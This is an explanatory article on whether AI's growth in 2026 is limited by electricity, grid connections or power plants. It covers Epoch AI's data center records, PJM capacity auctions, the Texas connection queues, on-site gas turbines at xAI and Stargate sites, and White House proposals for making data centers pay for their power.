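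Usage limits are weaker evidence of a computing shortage than outages are. An expert interviewed in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* says that someone who uses AI ten times as heavily costs the provider about ten times as much. A subscriber on a flat monthly plan pays the same regardless of use, so a company might limit its heaviest users even if it had computers to spare.

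By May, Anthropic had agreed to rent computing capacity from xAI, a competitor, and Semafor judged that the deal had solved its shortage, at least temporarily. Anthropic had customers it could not serve, while xAI evidently had powered chips it would rather rent out than use. So one AI company could be short of computing capacity in the same month that another had some to spare.

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's computing bill was almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A company short of customers would be unlikely to raise its spending so fast. But a rental contract covers the chip, the building and the electricity together, so the spending shows strong demand for computing capacity but not which of the three was scarce.

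### How fast the largest sites are growing

The largest data centers have kept growing, which may suggest that infrastructure is not holding AI back severely. Epoch AI estimates each site's capacity as an equivalent number of H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, and finds that the record capacity has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. The table lists some of the records.

| Date | Record site | Capacity in H100 equivalents |
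|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (xAI) | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 760,000 |

The record rose by more than 60 percent in the five months that included Kratsios's appearance at CES. Epoch expected xAI's second Colossus site to pass a million that summer, and by November it was calling the site the largest in the world.

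Record growth is evidence against the view that the United States has run out of power, but it does not refute the claim that infrastructure is the main constraint. A constraint is binding if companies would have built more without it, even if they are already growing very quickly. The records also come from the projects with the richest owners and the most favorable sites. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of data center capacity planned for 2026 was facing delay or cancellation, and attributes this to a shortage of power equipment. Plans are an imperfect baseline, since developers announce more than they can expect to finish. OpenAI's Stargate project, which Epoch projected would exceed 9 GW by 2029, had 0.3 GW running in April 2026.

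### Better chips and better algorithms

The invented firm could have escaped its power limit in another way, by replacing its old chips with ones that do more work per watt. Compute at a site is the product of two numbers:

compute = power × compute per unit of power.

The contributions of power and efficiency to computing growth can be estimated from Epoch's records. The computing record doubles every seven months, or grows about 3.3 times a year. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, or grown about 2.3 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Dividing the computing growth rate by the power growth rate leaves a gain of about 1.4 times a year from efficiency, which matches Epoch's separate estimate that AI hardware becomes roughly 40 percent more energy-efficient each year.

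So if the largest sites had been unable to get more power, their computing capacity could still have grown by about 40 percent a year, provided their owners kept replacing the chips. That would be substantial growth in most industries, but it is far below the tripling that AI companies have achieved. Most of the difference came from more power.

Better algorithms could matter more, since they reduce the compute a task needs. CSIS's *The AI Power Surge* recounts that when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with leading performance at a fraction of the usual computing cost, some people concluded that huge data centers might no longer be the limiting factor. In May, the energy-efficiency advocate Lovins (2025) wrote that technical efficiency in AI was quadrupling roughly every year, and warned that the rush to build data centers and power plants risked an "overbuild" costing hundreds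 of billions of dollars. The coal industry's 1999 claim that information technology would need half the nation's electricity by 2020 had proved far too high.

Efficiency lets a company do more with the power it has, but it does not by itself stop power from being the main constraint. If each gigawatt produces four times as many answers and customers want all of them, the company will still fill every building it can get, and another gigawatt will be worth more than before. Power stops being the main constraint only when people no longer want the extra output or another input runs out first. Ostrovsky finds that, so far, larger models and growing demand have outweighed the savings. Growth since DeepSeek's release supports this finding. The largest site has grown several times over, and Epoch estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute was still growing about fourfold a year in late 2026.

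Lovins's warning applies better to the 2030s. A power plant can run for forty years, and a few years of rapid demand growth are weak evidence of how much electricity AI will need for most of that time. McKinsey, which advises the companies that would build the new plants, considers the risk of wasted plants modest because other customers could use their electricity and many old coal plants are due to close.

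## Whether the shortage is of electricity or of grid connections

If energy is holding AI back, as Kratsios reportedly told his CES audience, the shortage could take three forms. A country can generate too little electricity over the year, which more plants and fuel would fix. It can generate enough over the year but have too few power plants for the few hours when demand peaks, which batteries, rarely used gas plants or customers willing to cut back could fix. Or it can have enough plants even for those hours but be unable to deliver power to the site where a company wants to build. Fixing that requires power lines, transformers and faster approvals, and a new plant on the wrong side of a congested line would not help.

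Texas shows how far average and peak demand can differ. In its busiest week ever, which ended on 22 August 2026, the ERCOT grid carried an average of 74.5 GW, as Mey (2026) reported for the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency. A month earlier, the grid had reached an hourly peak of 91.1 GW, according to EIA's *Hourly peak load in ERCOT set a new record* (2026). Average demand in the busiest week was therefore about 17 GW below what the grid had already shown it could supply. That difference could power sixteen one-gigawatt data centers, if they could get connected and stopped running during peaks.

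### How much electricity data centers use

American data centers used about 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4 percent of US electricity, according to a report that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory prepared for Congress in 2024. The laboratory expected them to use 325 to 580 terawatt-hours in 2028, or 6.7 to 12 percent of the total. The range is wide because nobody knew how many AI chips companies would install or how hard they would run them.

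AI accounts for only part of this. Epoch AI estimates that all the world's AI data centers had a combined capacity of about 30 GW at the end of 2025, close to the peak demand of New York State. If every one of them had been in the United States and had averaged 80 percent of its maximum, they would have used

30 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.8 ≈ 210 terawatt-hours a year,

or about 5 percent of American electricity. A country with a flexible power system can find 5 percent, so an annual shortage was unlikely to be the problem when Kratsios spoke.

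The pace of demand growth is harder to absorb than the total. American electricity use was almost flat from 2005 to 2023, and it last grew by 5 percent or more a year between the 1950s and the 1970s, when households were buying air conditioners and dishwashers. PJM, the largest grid operator, now expects its summer peak to rise from 156 GW in 2026 to 183 GW in 2030 and 222 GW in 2036. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a study for New Jersey's utility regulator, attributes most of that growth to data centers. The forecast growth is about 4 percent a year until 2030, not far below the postwar rate, and PJM's planning procedures date from the years when demand was flat.

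### From request to connection

Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* examines those procedures and argues that America has the electricity for its data centers but has trouble getting it to them. A developer first requests a connection of a certain size at a certain place. Engineers then carry out an impact study, which models the grid at peak demand and estimates the cost of upgrades. Many developers withdraw after seeing the estimate, and almost 40 percent of the withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came at this stage.

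For developers who stay in the queue, a further study determines how to physically connect the project to the grid, and they get another quote. If they accept it, they sign an interconnection agreement and the utility starts work on the upgrades. For agreements signed in 2023, the median time from request to signature was 34.2 months. The median power plant connected that year had waited 55 months, up from less than 20 months in 2005. These 2023 figures are for power plants. Data centers wait in a separate queue with similar steps.

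Withdrawals also delay the remaining projects. Once engineers assign an upgrade to one project, they assume in later studies that the upgrade will exist. If the developer withdraws and nobody builds the upgrade, the engineers may have to redo those studies, and the cost can shift to someone else. Works in Progress describes an extreme case in which a restudy raised the upgrade bill for a 242-megawatt wind project from $33.5 million to $99 million after the project was running.

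Regulators decided that grid operators should take requests in order of arrival and charge almost nothing for them. That was reasonable when the grid had spare room, but it now rewards developers for filing early and filing several requests. A developer who needs one 0.5 GW site can file in five places, see which one gets the lowest upgrade bill, and drop the other four. The queues then include 2.5 GW of demand for a 0.5 GW project. Others file before they have any customers, to hold a place. Each extra request lengthens the wait and makes costs harder to predict, which gives the next developer more reason to file several. Developers eventually withdrew 72 percent of the requests submitted since 2000.

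Grid operators have responded by demanding larger deposits and proof that a developer controls the land. They have also begun to study projects in groups, so that one withdrawal changes fewer of the results and several projects share the cost of a big power line. Works in Progress considers these reforms sensible but inadequate, because an operator still can't tell which projects are worth the most. It proposes auctioning places in a faster queue, reasoning that a developer with a doubtful project won't bid much. An auction would favor rich companies, including AI developers, who value a place in the queue more than almost anyone else does.

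### The queue in Texas

By mid-2026 large users had asked to connect more than 438 GW of new demand in Texas, nearly five times the July record, according to ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026). Data centers accounted for almost 90 percent of it, or about 390 GW, compared with 143.5 GW the previous October.

Most of these data centers will never be built, since running them all at 80 percent of their maximum would take about 2,700 terawatt-hours a year, roughly two-thirds of US consumption in 2023. Only a small fraction of the proposed projects have started drawing power, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*. ERCOT designed its process for 40 to 50 large projects and then received 225 new requests, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*. It now studies projects in batches, starting with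 one called Batch Zero, and developers must show technical studies and financial commitments to be included.

Texas also wants to know how much of the connection queue consists of real projects. ABC13's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026) reports that after Governor Greg Abbott halted new data center connections, officials prepared to check 250 to 300 projects, most of them data centers, with a combined demand of 200 GW.

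Forecasts for Texas are of limited use until that is settled. In April, ERCOT's preliminary forecast put peak demand at 368 GW in 2032, including more than 250 GW from large projects. By September, Ascend Analytics' *ERCOT Load Continues to Reach Record Highs* (2026) cited a long-term ERCOT forecast of 154 GW for 2035 and gave Ascend's own estimate of 120 GW for 2030. Texas would need to add about a third to its present grid to meet demand of 120 GW, and to build three more grids of the same size to meet 368 GW.

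The Texas grid has coped so far, with help from solar power and batteries. Cobler (2026), in *ERCOT*, reported in July that the grid was meeting record demand but could falter if demand doubled by 2032. DiGangi (2026), in *ERCOT load continues to reach record highs*, found that load then stayed above the 2023 record for six straight weeks. Texas also connects new plants faster than other regions do. It lets them start running before the utility has finished upgrading the lines, provided they shut down when those lines are full. Works in Progress attributes much of the state's speed to this policy, known as "connect and manage." Other grids offer the same option, but developers there choose the slower, guaranteed connection for 87 percent of the capacity they request, because without it they would lose the payments plants receive for being available at peak demand.

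### PJM's capacity auctions

Those availability payments provide the best evidence of a peak shortage. PJM forecasts the highest demand for a future year, which runs from June to May, and adds a reserve in case plants break down or the weather is extreme. Power suppliers then offer capacity at a price. PJM accepts offers, cheapest first, until it has enough capacity or there are no more offers, and it pays every accepted supplier the same price. A small increase in demand can therefore be very expensive, because if PJM needs a few more plants and only costly ones are left, it pays the higher price to all the others too.

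| Year of result | Period covered | Price per megawatt-day | Total | Shortfall against PJM's target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | None |
| July 2024 | 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | None |
| July 2025 | 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | None |
| December 2025 | 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 6.5 GW |
| July 2026 | 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 6.8 GW |

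The prices come from Lahvis and colleagues, and Energy Central's *PJM's latest capacity auction* gives the first three totals. The total is the price multiplied by the capacity bought and the days in a year. For the latest auction,

$325 × 138,318 megawatts × 365 days ≈ $16.4 billion.

The price has barely moved since 2025 because PJM and the region's governors agreed to cap it. Without the cap, the July 2026 price would have been nearly $555 and the total $29.7 billion, according to Utility Dive. Utility Dive also reported an estimate by PJM's independent market monitor that the cap saved buyers $13.1 billion in the two previous capped auctions. The shortage was therefore getting worse even though prices stayed nearly flat from 2025 to 2028.

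PJM has 14.7 percent more capacity than it expects to need at the 2028/29 peak, but its target is about 20 percent, the level at which it would expect to run short of power once in ten years. PJM (2026) stressed that missing the target means operating with thinner reserves and more risk, not that there will be blackouts. It first missed the target across its whole region in December 2025. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes that miss to an "unprecedented surge in data center load" and to supply chain problems.

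### How an auction price reaches a household

PJM charges the companies that sell electricity to households, largely according to how much their customers use when the region's demand peaks, and those companies pass the cost on. For a household that draws 2 kilowatts at the peak, the capacity cost would be about $1.76 a month at the price set in 2023, $16 at the July 2024 price, and $20 at the July 2026 price. Bills change when the period a price covers begins, so households started paying for the July 2024 jump in June 2025. They should see little further change in June 2028, because the latest price is close to the one before.

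PJM notes that a utility with its own plants or a long-term contract is protected from the auction price for the power it gets that way. New Jersey's utilities mostly buy from the market instead, and average bills there rose by 17 to 20 percent in 2025. Large customers also face higher charges. One energy executive calculated that a 10-megawatt factory's monthly capacity charge would rise from about $6,000 in 2024 to $70,000 in 2028.

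Capacity auctions explain only part of the increase. Wholesale power costs in PJM rose from $43.5 billion in 2024 to $67 billion in 2025, according to figures that Utility Dive reported. Capacity went from 6.5 percent of the total to about 16 percent, adding about $8 billion. Energy accounted for more of the increase, about $14 billion, though data centers raise energy prices as well.

Joseph Bowring, president of PJM's market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, attributed $29.4 billion (46 percent) of the $63.6 billion in capacity charges from the last four auctions to existing and expected data centers, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). Bowring wants data centers to contract for their own generation or buy capacity in a separate auction under 15-year contracts. He says that under PJM's current rules, the technology companies can't keep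 their White House promise to protect other customers, because everyone in the auction pays the same price.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on chips and energy, puts more of the blame on PJM. In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) rebuilt the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy and estimated that errors in it cost customers $12 billion from 2025 to 2027. If they are right, part of the price came from bad modeling rather than physical scarcity. Data centers would still have raised the price, because each new one pushed PJM further up the price curve even if PJM was already buying too much.

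### Is there a shortage of power plants?

Works in Progress argues that the problem is delivery, based largely on the queues for grid connections. Every American grid has more generating capacity waiting to connect than peak demand. It estimates that the $14.7 billion PJM auction would have cost 63 percent less if 30 percent of the renewable projects that had waited five years or more in PJM had been connected. Congestion, which forces operators to run expensive local plants because cheaper power can't get through, helped raise the cost of grid inefficiencies to $11.5 billion in 2023.

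Northern Illinois is an example of how delivery can be the problem even where plants are plentiful. Wholesale prices there fell below zero last winter because the power could not be sent elsewhere, according to a consumer advocate quoted by Utility Dive. Yet without the price cap, the area would have paid $777 per megawatt-day in the July auction, far more than the rest of PJM. It had too much electricity at some hours and too little at others, and better lines would have helped with both.

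But a project that gets a connection may still not be built. PJM (2024) reported in July that about 38 GW of projects had cleared its queue but remained unbuilt because of financing, supply chains, and siting or permitting. That is more than five times the later shortfall, and a faster queue would have done little to get those projects built. The price then rose ninefold and stayed high, yet the July 2026 auction attracted only 525 MW of new capacity, while the forecast peak had grown by about 2,000 MW.

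Lahvis and colleagues give several reasons for the weak response. Equipment for gas plants is scarce and expensive worldwide. PJM guarantees its price for only one year, but a plant lasts decades, and developers don't know what the auction rules will be later or whether the data centers will arrive. Julia Hoos of Aurora Energy Research, a consultancy, adds that a new plant needs "significantly more" than the capped price to pay for itself. PJM has also been holding its auctions close together to catch up after delays, which leaves little time to build anything before the capacity is due.

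In Texas, too, some analysts see generation as the main limit. Ascend expects more than 80 percent of the new large loads seeking a connection to lack matching generation by 2030, according to *Texas Hits New Peak Demand Record, but Supply Constraints will Limit Growth* (Wilden, 2026). The figure is less alarming than it sounds because it counts every request in the queue as demand. If 80 percent of the requests are duplicates or speculative, a grid could leave all of those without power and still serve every data center that gets built.

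The same doubt now applies to PJM's shortfall. PJM planned a special "backstop" purchase to cover the missing 6.8 GW, and told federal regulators that data center demand could grow by 70 GW by 2038, as Howland (2026) reports in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*. The regulators approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay. PJM postponed the purchase, as Howland (2026) reports in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*. Utilities then cut their forecasts for large users, and by November analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought that PJM might need to buy as little as 0.63 GW, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*. That would reduce the planned purchase by more than nine-tenths without any new power plants.

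PJM's auctions are weaker evidence that America is running out of power than some people claim. PJM's reserves have shrunk, and it has had difficulty attracting new plants. But the size of the shortage depends on data centers that may never open, and forecasts of their demand can change by several gigawatts in a few months. The problem of delivering power is much less hypothetical for a company that has a finished building and no electricity.

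### Customers that switch off

A peak shortage lasts for only a few hours a year, so a grid can also relieve it by getting large users to cut back. Researchers at Duke University estimated how much difference this could make in *Rethinking Load Growth*, a 2025 study led by Tyler Norris. They took hourly demand on 22 grids that together cover about 95 percent of the country's peak and asked how much constant new load each could accept without going above the peaks it was already built for. If D is existing demand in an hour, L the new load and P the old peak, the new users must cut back in that hour by

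max(0, D + L − P).

In most hours D is far below P and the cut is zero. Norris and his colleagues raised L until the cuts over a year reached a small percentage of the energy the new users would otherwise have consumed. The grids could accept 76 GW of new load at 0.25 percent, 98 GW at 0.5 percent, and 126 GW at 1 percent. The lowest figure is more than twice the 30 GW that Epoch counted in AI data centers worldwide at the end of 2025.

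A cut of 0.25 percent equals about 22 hours of complete shutdown a year. The researchers found that the cuts would usually be partial, spread over some 85 hours and lasting less than two hours at a time. Data centers could move work elsewhere, slow down or switch to batteries and backup generators.

A company that could avoid the capacity charge by switching off its AI chips would probably save a lot of money. A gigawatt of capacity costs about $119 million a year at PJM's latest price. At Anthropic's lease prices, a gigawatt of AI chips costs about $7 billion a year, or $0.8 million an hour, so 22 idle hours would waste less than $18 million. The savings could disappear if the company lost a lot of revenue or annoyed its customers, which is possible if a chatbot slows down on the hottest afternoon of the year.

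Large users in Texas already cut back at summer peaks, because their share of the transmission bill depends on how much power they use at those times. This doesn't always keep demand down. On 22 July, demand was very high despite the usual reductions, according to Grid Status' *Another Record Bites the Dust*. In PJM, customers sold 277 megawatts less demand reduction in the July auction than in the previous one, even though the price was at the cap. PJM is drafting its own "connect and manage" rules, which would let data centers connect sooner if they agree to be flexible when the grid is strained.

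The Duke study estimates spare capacity across the system as a whole and leaves out bottlenecks on individual lines. Even if a data center promises to switch off at the peak, the local substation may be too small to supply it during the other 8,700 hours of the year. Flexibility could therefore greatly ease a shortage of electricity at the peak, but it would only sometimes help with delivering electricity to the site.

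### What money can buy

PJM's prices support Epoch AI's argument that companies able to afford the chips can also afford the electricity. Even the uncapped price of $555 would come to about $200 million a year for a gigawatt, or 3 percent of what the chips cost. An AI company could pay several times the price needed to support a new power plant without adding much to its total costs.

In PJM's auction, however, an AI company can't offer to pay more on its own. It pays the same price as a household, and the governors capped that price to protect households. The cap therefore also limits what the customers who can best afford it pay toward new plants. Bowring's separate auction would let AI companies bid what power is worth to them without raising everyone else's bills, an advantage he mentions only in part. Some companies have stopped waiting and are building generators on their own sites.

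The rapid growth of the largest sites in Epoch's records also supports its optimism, because they could not have grown that way if no one could get large amounts of electricity to a single place. If delivery did become a firm limit at the biggest sites, a developer could divide the work among several. Sevilla and Troynikov, writing for Epoch in October 2025, described how a company could spread a 10 GW training run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. They expected developers to build multi-gigawatt sites before trying this, presumably because one site is simpler to run.

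Spending more does less to shorten delays, since a company can't get a transformer at any price before the factory has made it. Epoch could therefore be right about the next decade while Kratsios is right about January 2026.

### The comparison with China

American officials and executives often point to China when they argue that the United States is short of power. In 2024 China added about 429 GW of generating capacity and the United States about 49 GW, according to each government's statistics. This nearly nine-to-one ratio exaggerates the difference in usable electricity, because almost two-thirds of China's additions were solar panels, which on average produce only about a seventh of their maximum output in China. Consumption is a fairer measure, and the gap is still large. China's electricity use grew by more than 600 terawatt-hours in 2024, over three times what all American data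 centers used in 2023.

This shows that a large country can build power plants and lines much faster than the United States does now. If AI's electricity demand keeps doubling, China will meet it more easily than the United States, where some companies wait four years for a grid connection.

American electricity supply grew slowly for two decades mainly because demand was flat, and a utility that builds plants nobody needs loses money or overcharges its customers. China was supplying new factories, air conditioners and electric cars, so its faster growth doesn't show that the United States is unable to build. PJM provides better evidence of American weakness, because very little new capacity came there after prices rose ninefold, even though demand was plainly growing.

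China's power plants are weak evidence of who leads in AI, because power is useful for AI only with chips to run on it, and American export controls keep the most advanced chips out of China. In November 2026 the largest AI data center in the world was xAI's second Colossus site, in the United States, which had added about a ninth as much generating capacity as China.

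## Data centers that supply their own power

At CES, Kratsios proposed that anyone who builds a data center also build its power supply. A company with its own generators doesn't have to wait years for a grid connection, and other customers don't have to pay for the plants and lines it would otherwise use. The administration has since applied the idea to several arrangements, some of which protect households better than others.

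### Four arrangements and who pays

A new data center can raise household bills by forcing a region to buy more generation at a higher price. It can also require new lines and substations, and the utility spreads their cost over all its customers. If the data center closes early or never opens, those customers keep paying for equipment that nobody needs.

A site with no grid connection avoids all of this. Its owner pays for the generators and takes the loss if the project fails. But an off-grid site pays nothing toward the cost of the existing grid. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a utility has $2 billion a year in fixed costs and sells 20 terawatt-hours, so it must collect 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover them. If a data center joined, paid for everything built to serve it and added $200 million a year toward the old costs, the other customers' share would fall to 9 cents per kilowatt-hour.

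When a data center has its own power plant and uses the grid as backup, its effect on the grid depends on how much backup the company wants. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) compares sites that each use 1,000 MW. One has 1,200 MW of generators and the right to import 1,000 MW. It may draw almost no grid power for months, but if its generators fail in a heat wave, the grid has to supply the whole load. Planners must keep enough plants and lines available for such a failure, and other customers share the cost unless the company pays for the standby service. If a site with the same generators had an import limit of 250 MW, it would have to replace or switch off at least 750 MW during the failure.

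A company can also stay on the grid and pay a developer to build a plant elsewhere. This keeps prices down if the plant is new, is in the same region and runs when demand peaks. A distant solar farm might match a data center's annual consumption but supply no power to PJM on a January evening. Buying the output of an existing plant adds no supply. In May 2026, Texas regulators approved an arrangement between a 760 MW data center and a 1,099 MW gas plant in Freestone County. According to Holbrook and colleagues, data centers in such deals must cut their use or switch to backup when ERCOT needs the power, so that the plant can return its full output to the grid within 30 minutes.

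A data center that pays for its grid upgrades protects households only from the cost of the wires. The region still needs another gigawatt of generation, and in PJM every customer pays the resulting price. A company that also funds new generation covers the two largest costs and can help pay for the existing grid. For ratepayers, that could be better than the separate power supply Kratsios recommended.

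### What speed is worth

Electricity for a 1 GW site costs about $700 million a year at $80 per megawatt-hour, but the site can earn far more. In September 2025 Microsoft agreed to pay the cloud company Nebius $17.4 billion over five years for 300 MW of computing capacity in Vineland, New Jersey. Michael Thomas, who runs Cleanview, a firm that tracks data center and power projects, puts the rent at $11.6 million per megawatt per year in *Bypassing the Grid*. At that rate a gigawatt brings in nearly $1 billion a month, so opening about three weeks sooner would bring in enough to cover paying double for a year's electricity.

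That comparison uses revenue, which doesn't subtract the cost of chips, about $7 billion per gigawatt per year at the prices Anthropic pays. After chips and electricity, about $4 billion a year remains for buildings, staff and profit, and the break-even point moves from three weeks to about two months. Grid connections can take years, so the extra cost is still easy to justify.

Holbrook and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate that a gigawatt can earn $100 billion a year from answering customers' requests, enough to repay a $5 billion power plant in 20 days. That revenue is almost nine times the rent Microsoft agreed to pay, and earning it would require every chip to be doing well-paid work, although AI companies also use many chips for training. But even on cautious assumptions, the plant is a small part of the budget. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* puts the capital cost of one Microsoft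 site in Texas at $25.5 billion for 672 MW of computing equipment, or about $38 billion per gigawatt.

### Memphis and Abilene

Utilities told xAI that it would take years to power its first data center in Memphis, Tennessee. The company brought in gas generators on trailers in June 2024 and had its first chips running that September, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*. At one point, aerial photographs showed 35 turbines on a site with a permit for 15. The local utility was supplying 150 MW by May 2025 and appears to have doubled that since. xAI then removed most of the temporary turbines, leaving 12 with a combined capacity of about 198 MW.

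Colossus 2, its much larger successor, had no utility power in May 2026. It ran on turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Cleanview counted 59 of them in satellite images, with about 1.3 GW of capacity. Mississippi considers trailer-mounted turbines temporary and lets them run for up to a year without an air permit. The NAACP and two environmental law groups sued in April, alleging that xAI needed permits. When the NAACP asked for an emergency order to shut the turbines down, xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them. The state had approved 41 permanent turbines in March, but xAI had not yet installed any.

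Anthropic eased its computing shortage that spring by agreeing to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity at the two Colossus sites. The deal shows why xAI took the legal risk. In April its parent company, SpaceX, had agreed to buy mobile turbines for about $2 billion, less than two months of Anthropic's full rent.

The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had a grid connection from the start. Its developer, Crusoe, opened the first 200 MW in September 2025 and finished a 360 MW gas plant in January 2026, after 13 months of work, according to Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*. The grid therefore probably powered the first buildings. Texas approved the gas plant only six days after Crusoe applied for a permit, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*.

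Crusoe has ordered 29 turbines from GE Vernova, totaling nearly 1 GW, and Cleanview thinks most of them could go to Abilene. OpenAI could then train models there before the full grid connection is ready, after which the turbines would become backup. Relying on the turbines is less risky for training than for serving customers, because a training run can resume from a saved copy after a power failure, while customers would lose service.

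Colossus 2 is the only one of these sites that runs the way Kratsios described, though the Memphis utility has studied supplying it with between 260 MW and 1.1 GW. Most developers plan to connect to the grid eventually. Holbrook and colleagues explain that a large shared system is usually cheaper and more reliable than a private one, so developers use on-site power until they can connect.

### How much has been built

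By mid-2026 Thomas had found 59 American data center projects with plans to generate power on site. Their combined capacity of about 90 GW was more than a quarter of all planned data center capacity in the country. In February, Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* had counted 46 projects totaling 56 GW.

| Status of the power plant | Projects | Capacity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 33 | 53.3 GW | 60% |
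| Permitted | 16 | 32.5 GW | 36% |
| Under construction | 6 | 1.1 GW | 1.2% |
| Operating | 4 | 2.0 GW | 2.2% |

xAI owned three-quarters of the operating capacity. The research group BloombergNEF also found 2 GW of on-site gas power in operation, though its figure covers the whole world, according to Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). It put capacity under construction at 7.5 GW, far above the figure in the table. Thomas gets a similar number, 7.8 GW, when he includes sites where builders have started on the data center but not on its power plant.

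SemiAnalysis counts 75 GW of firm equipment orders for on-site AI power. Orders are better evidence than announcements, but a resale market has already formed for turbines from failed projects. SemiAnalysis and Cleanview both expect about 3 GW to be running by the end of 2026. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* projects 5 to 13 GW by the end of 2027, depending mostly on delays.

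### Turbines, pipelines, permits and backup

Utilities usually buy large combined-cycle turbines, which use their own waste heat to generate more power. The wait for one has reached seven years in some cases. Data center developers have turned to smaller machines, including ship engines, generators derived from truck engines and turbines rebuilt from old Boeing 747 engines. Crusoe placed a $1.25 billion order with Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power generator. Buyers also pay for someone else's place in line. In one sale that Holbrook and colleagues cite, the buyer paid 16 percent more than the original price, or 46 percent more with all costs included.

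The United States has plenty of gas, but a plant needs a pipeline with spare capacity. Oracle and OpenAI plan 2.45 GW of on-site power for Project Jupiter, a Stargate site in New Mexico. Its pipeline was due to enter service on 15 August 2026, but on that date it still had no approved route. The pipeline company now aims for February 2027, and SemiAnalysis expects gas in April or May. Building a pipeline is easier for developers in Texas, where a line that stays within the state needs approval from only one state agency, apart from land rights and federal permits for water crossings.

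Air permits depend on how much a plant would emit if it ran at full power all year. A typical gas turbine plant that could emit more than 250 US tons of a pollutant needs a full federal review, which can add years. Even with good controls, a 250 MW plant comes close to that limit for nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. At 0.10 grams per kilowatt-hour, it would emit

250,000 kW × 8,760 hours × 0.10 g ≈ 219 metric tons, or 241 US tons.

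Project Jupiter's developer tried to stay under the limit by dividing its turbines between two plants. One plant could have emitted 521 tons a year, but the developer offered to cap it at 248.9. State officials doubted that they could enforce a cap so close to the limit, and the developer lowered it to 245. After more than 7,000 public comments, the developer withdrew the applications and switched to fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it and would emit about 37 tons a year. In August, the state's supreme court suspended the new permit proceeding.

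An off-grid site also has to provide its own backup. Some developers plan to have power 99 or 99.9 percent of the time, which leaves about 88 hours or 9 hours a year without it. Adding a grid connection could cut those hours by 90 percent. AI training also makes power demand fluctuate quickly. At Colossus 1, demand swung by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. Such swings wear out turbine shafts, and xAI installed large batteries to smooth them. On a regional grid, the spinning generators of many power plants help absorb them.

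### The White House and PJM

Nine days after Kratsios spoke at CES, the administration proposed that technology companies pay for new power plants without having to build them. Energy Secretary Chris Wright and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum joined the governors of all 13 PJM states in asking PJM, the grid operator, to hold an emergency auction. The new plants would be worth more than $15 billion, according to the Department of Energy's *Trump Administration Calls for Emergency Power Auction to Build Big Power Plants* (2026). Their owners would get 15 years of guaranteed revenue, and data centers would bear the cost unless they had secured their own new capacity or agreed to use less power during shortages.

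The 15-year guarantee addressed a weakness in PJM's ordinary auctions, which guarantee a price for only one year. The signers also wanted to extend the cap on capacity prices by two years, according to Inside Climate News' *Clean Energy Advocates Criticize ‘Glaring’ Omission in White House Plan*. The plan reflected Kratsios's concern about household bills but not his objection to drawing on the larger grid.

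The officials could not order PJM to comply. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves the rules of wholesale power markets, and states decide how retail customers share the costs. PJM initially resisted, according to E&E News' *White House, states plunge into power market politics*. PJM filed a plan on 31 July and intended to start taking offers on 30 September, roughly when the governors had wanted the auction to take place.

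FERC objected to the way PJM would divide the cost, and PJM postponed the auction. PJM (2026) submitted a new version on 29 October that changed the cost formula and the financial guarantees required of electricity suppliers. Bidding would open on 1 March 2027, with winners named on 10 May, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *PJM Fixes Data Center Power Auction, Aims for March 2027 Restart* (2026). If PJM keeps to that schedule, the first winners will be named almost 16 months after the request for an emergency auction.

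PJM also proposed a rule much closer to what Kratsios had in mind. A large new user would have to bring new capacity, have its needs covered by the emergency purchase, or risk losing power during shortages (Data Center Frontier, *PJM’s New Data Center Power Equation*). In October FERC rejected most of the proposal, finding that the plan to cut off users without matching generation intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). That month the Energy Department was still urging PJM to make large new users pay for the generation and infrastructure they need.

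### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

Trump took the idea nationwide in his State of the Union address on 24 February. Tom's Hardware's *Trump orders Big Tech to generate its own power* quotes him as saying of the technology companies, "I'm telling them, they can build their own plant." He had not issued an order, despite the article's title. On 4 March, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a voluntary pledge at the White House. Anthropic was not among the first signers.

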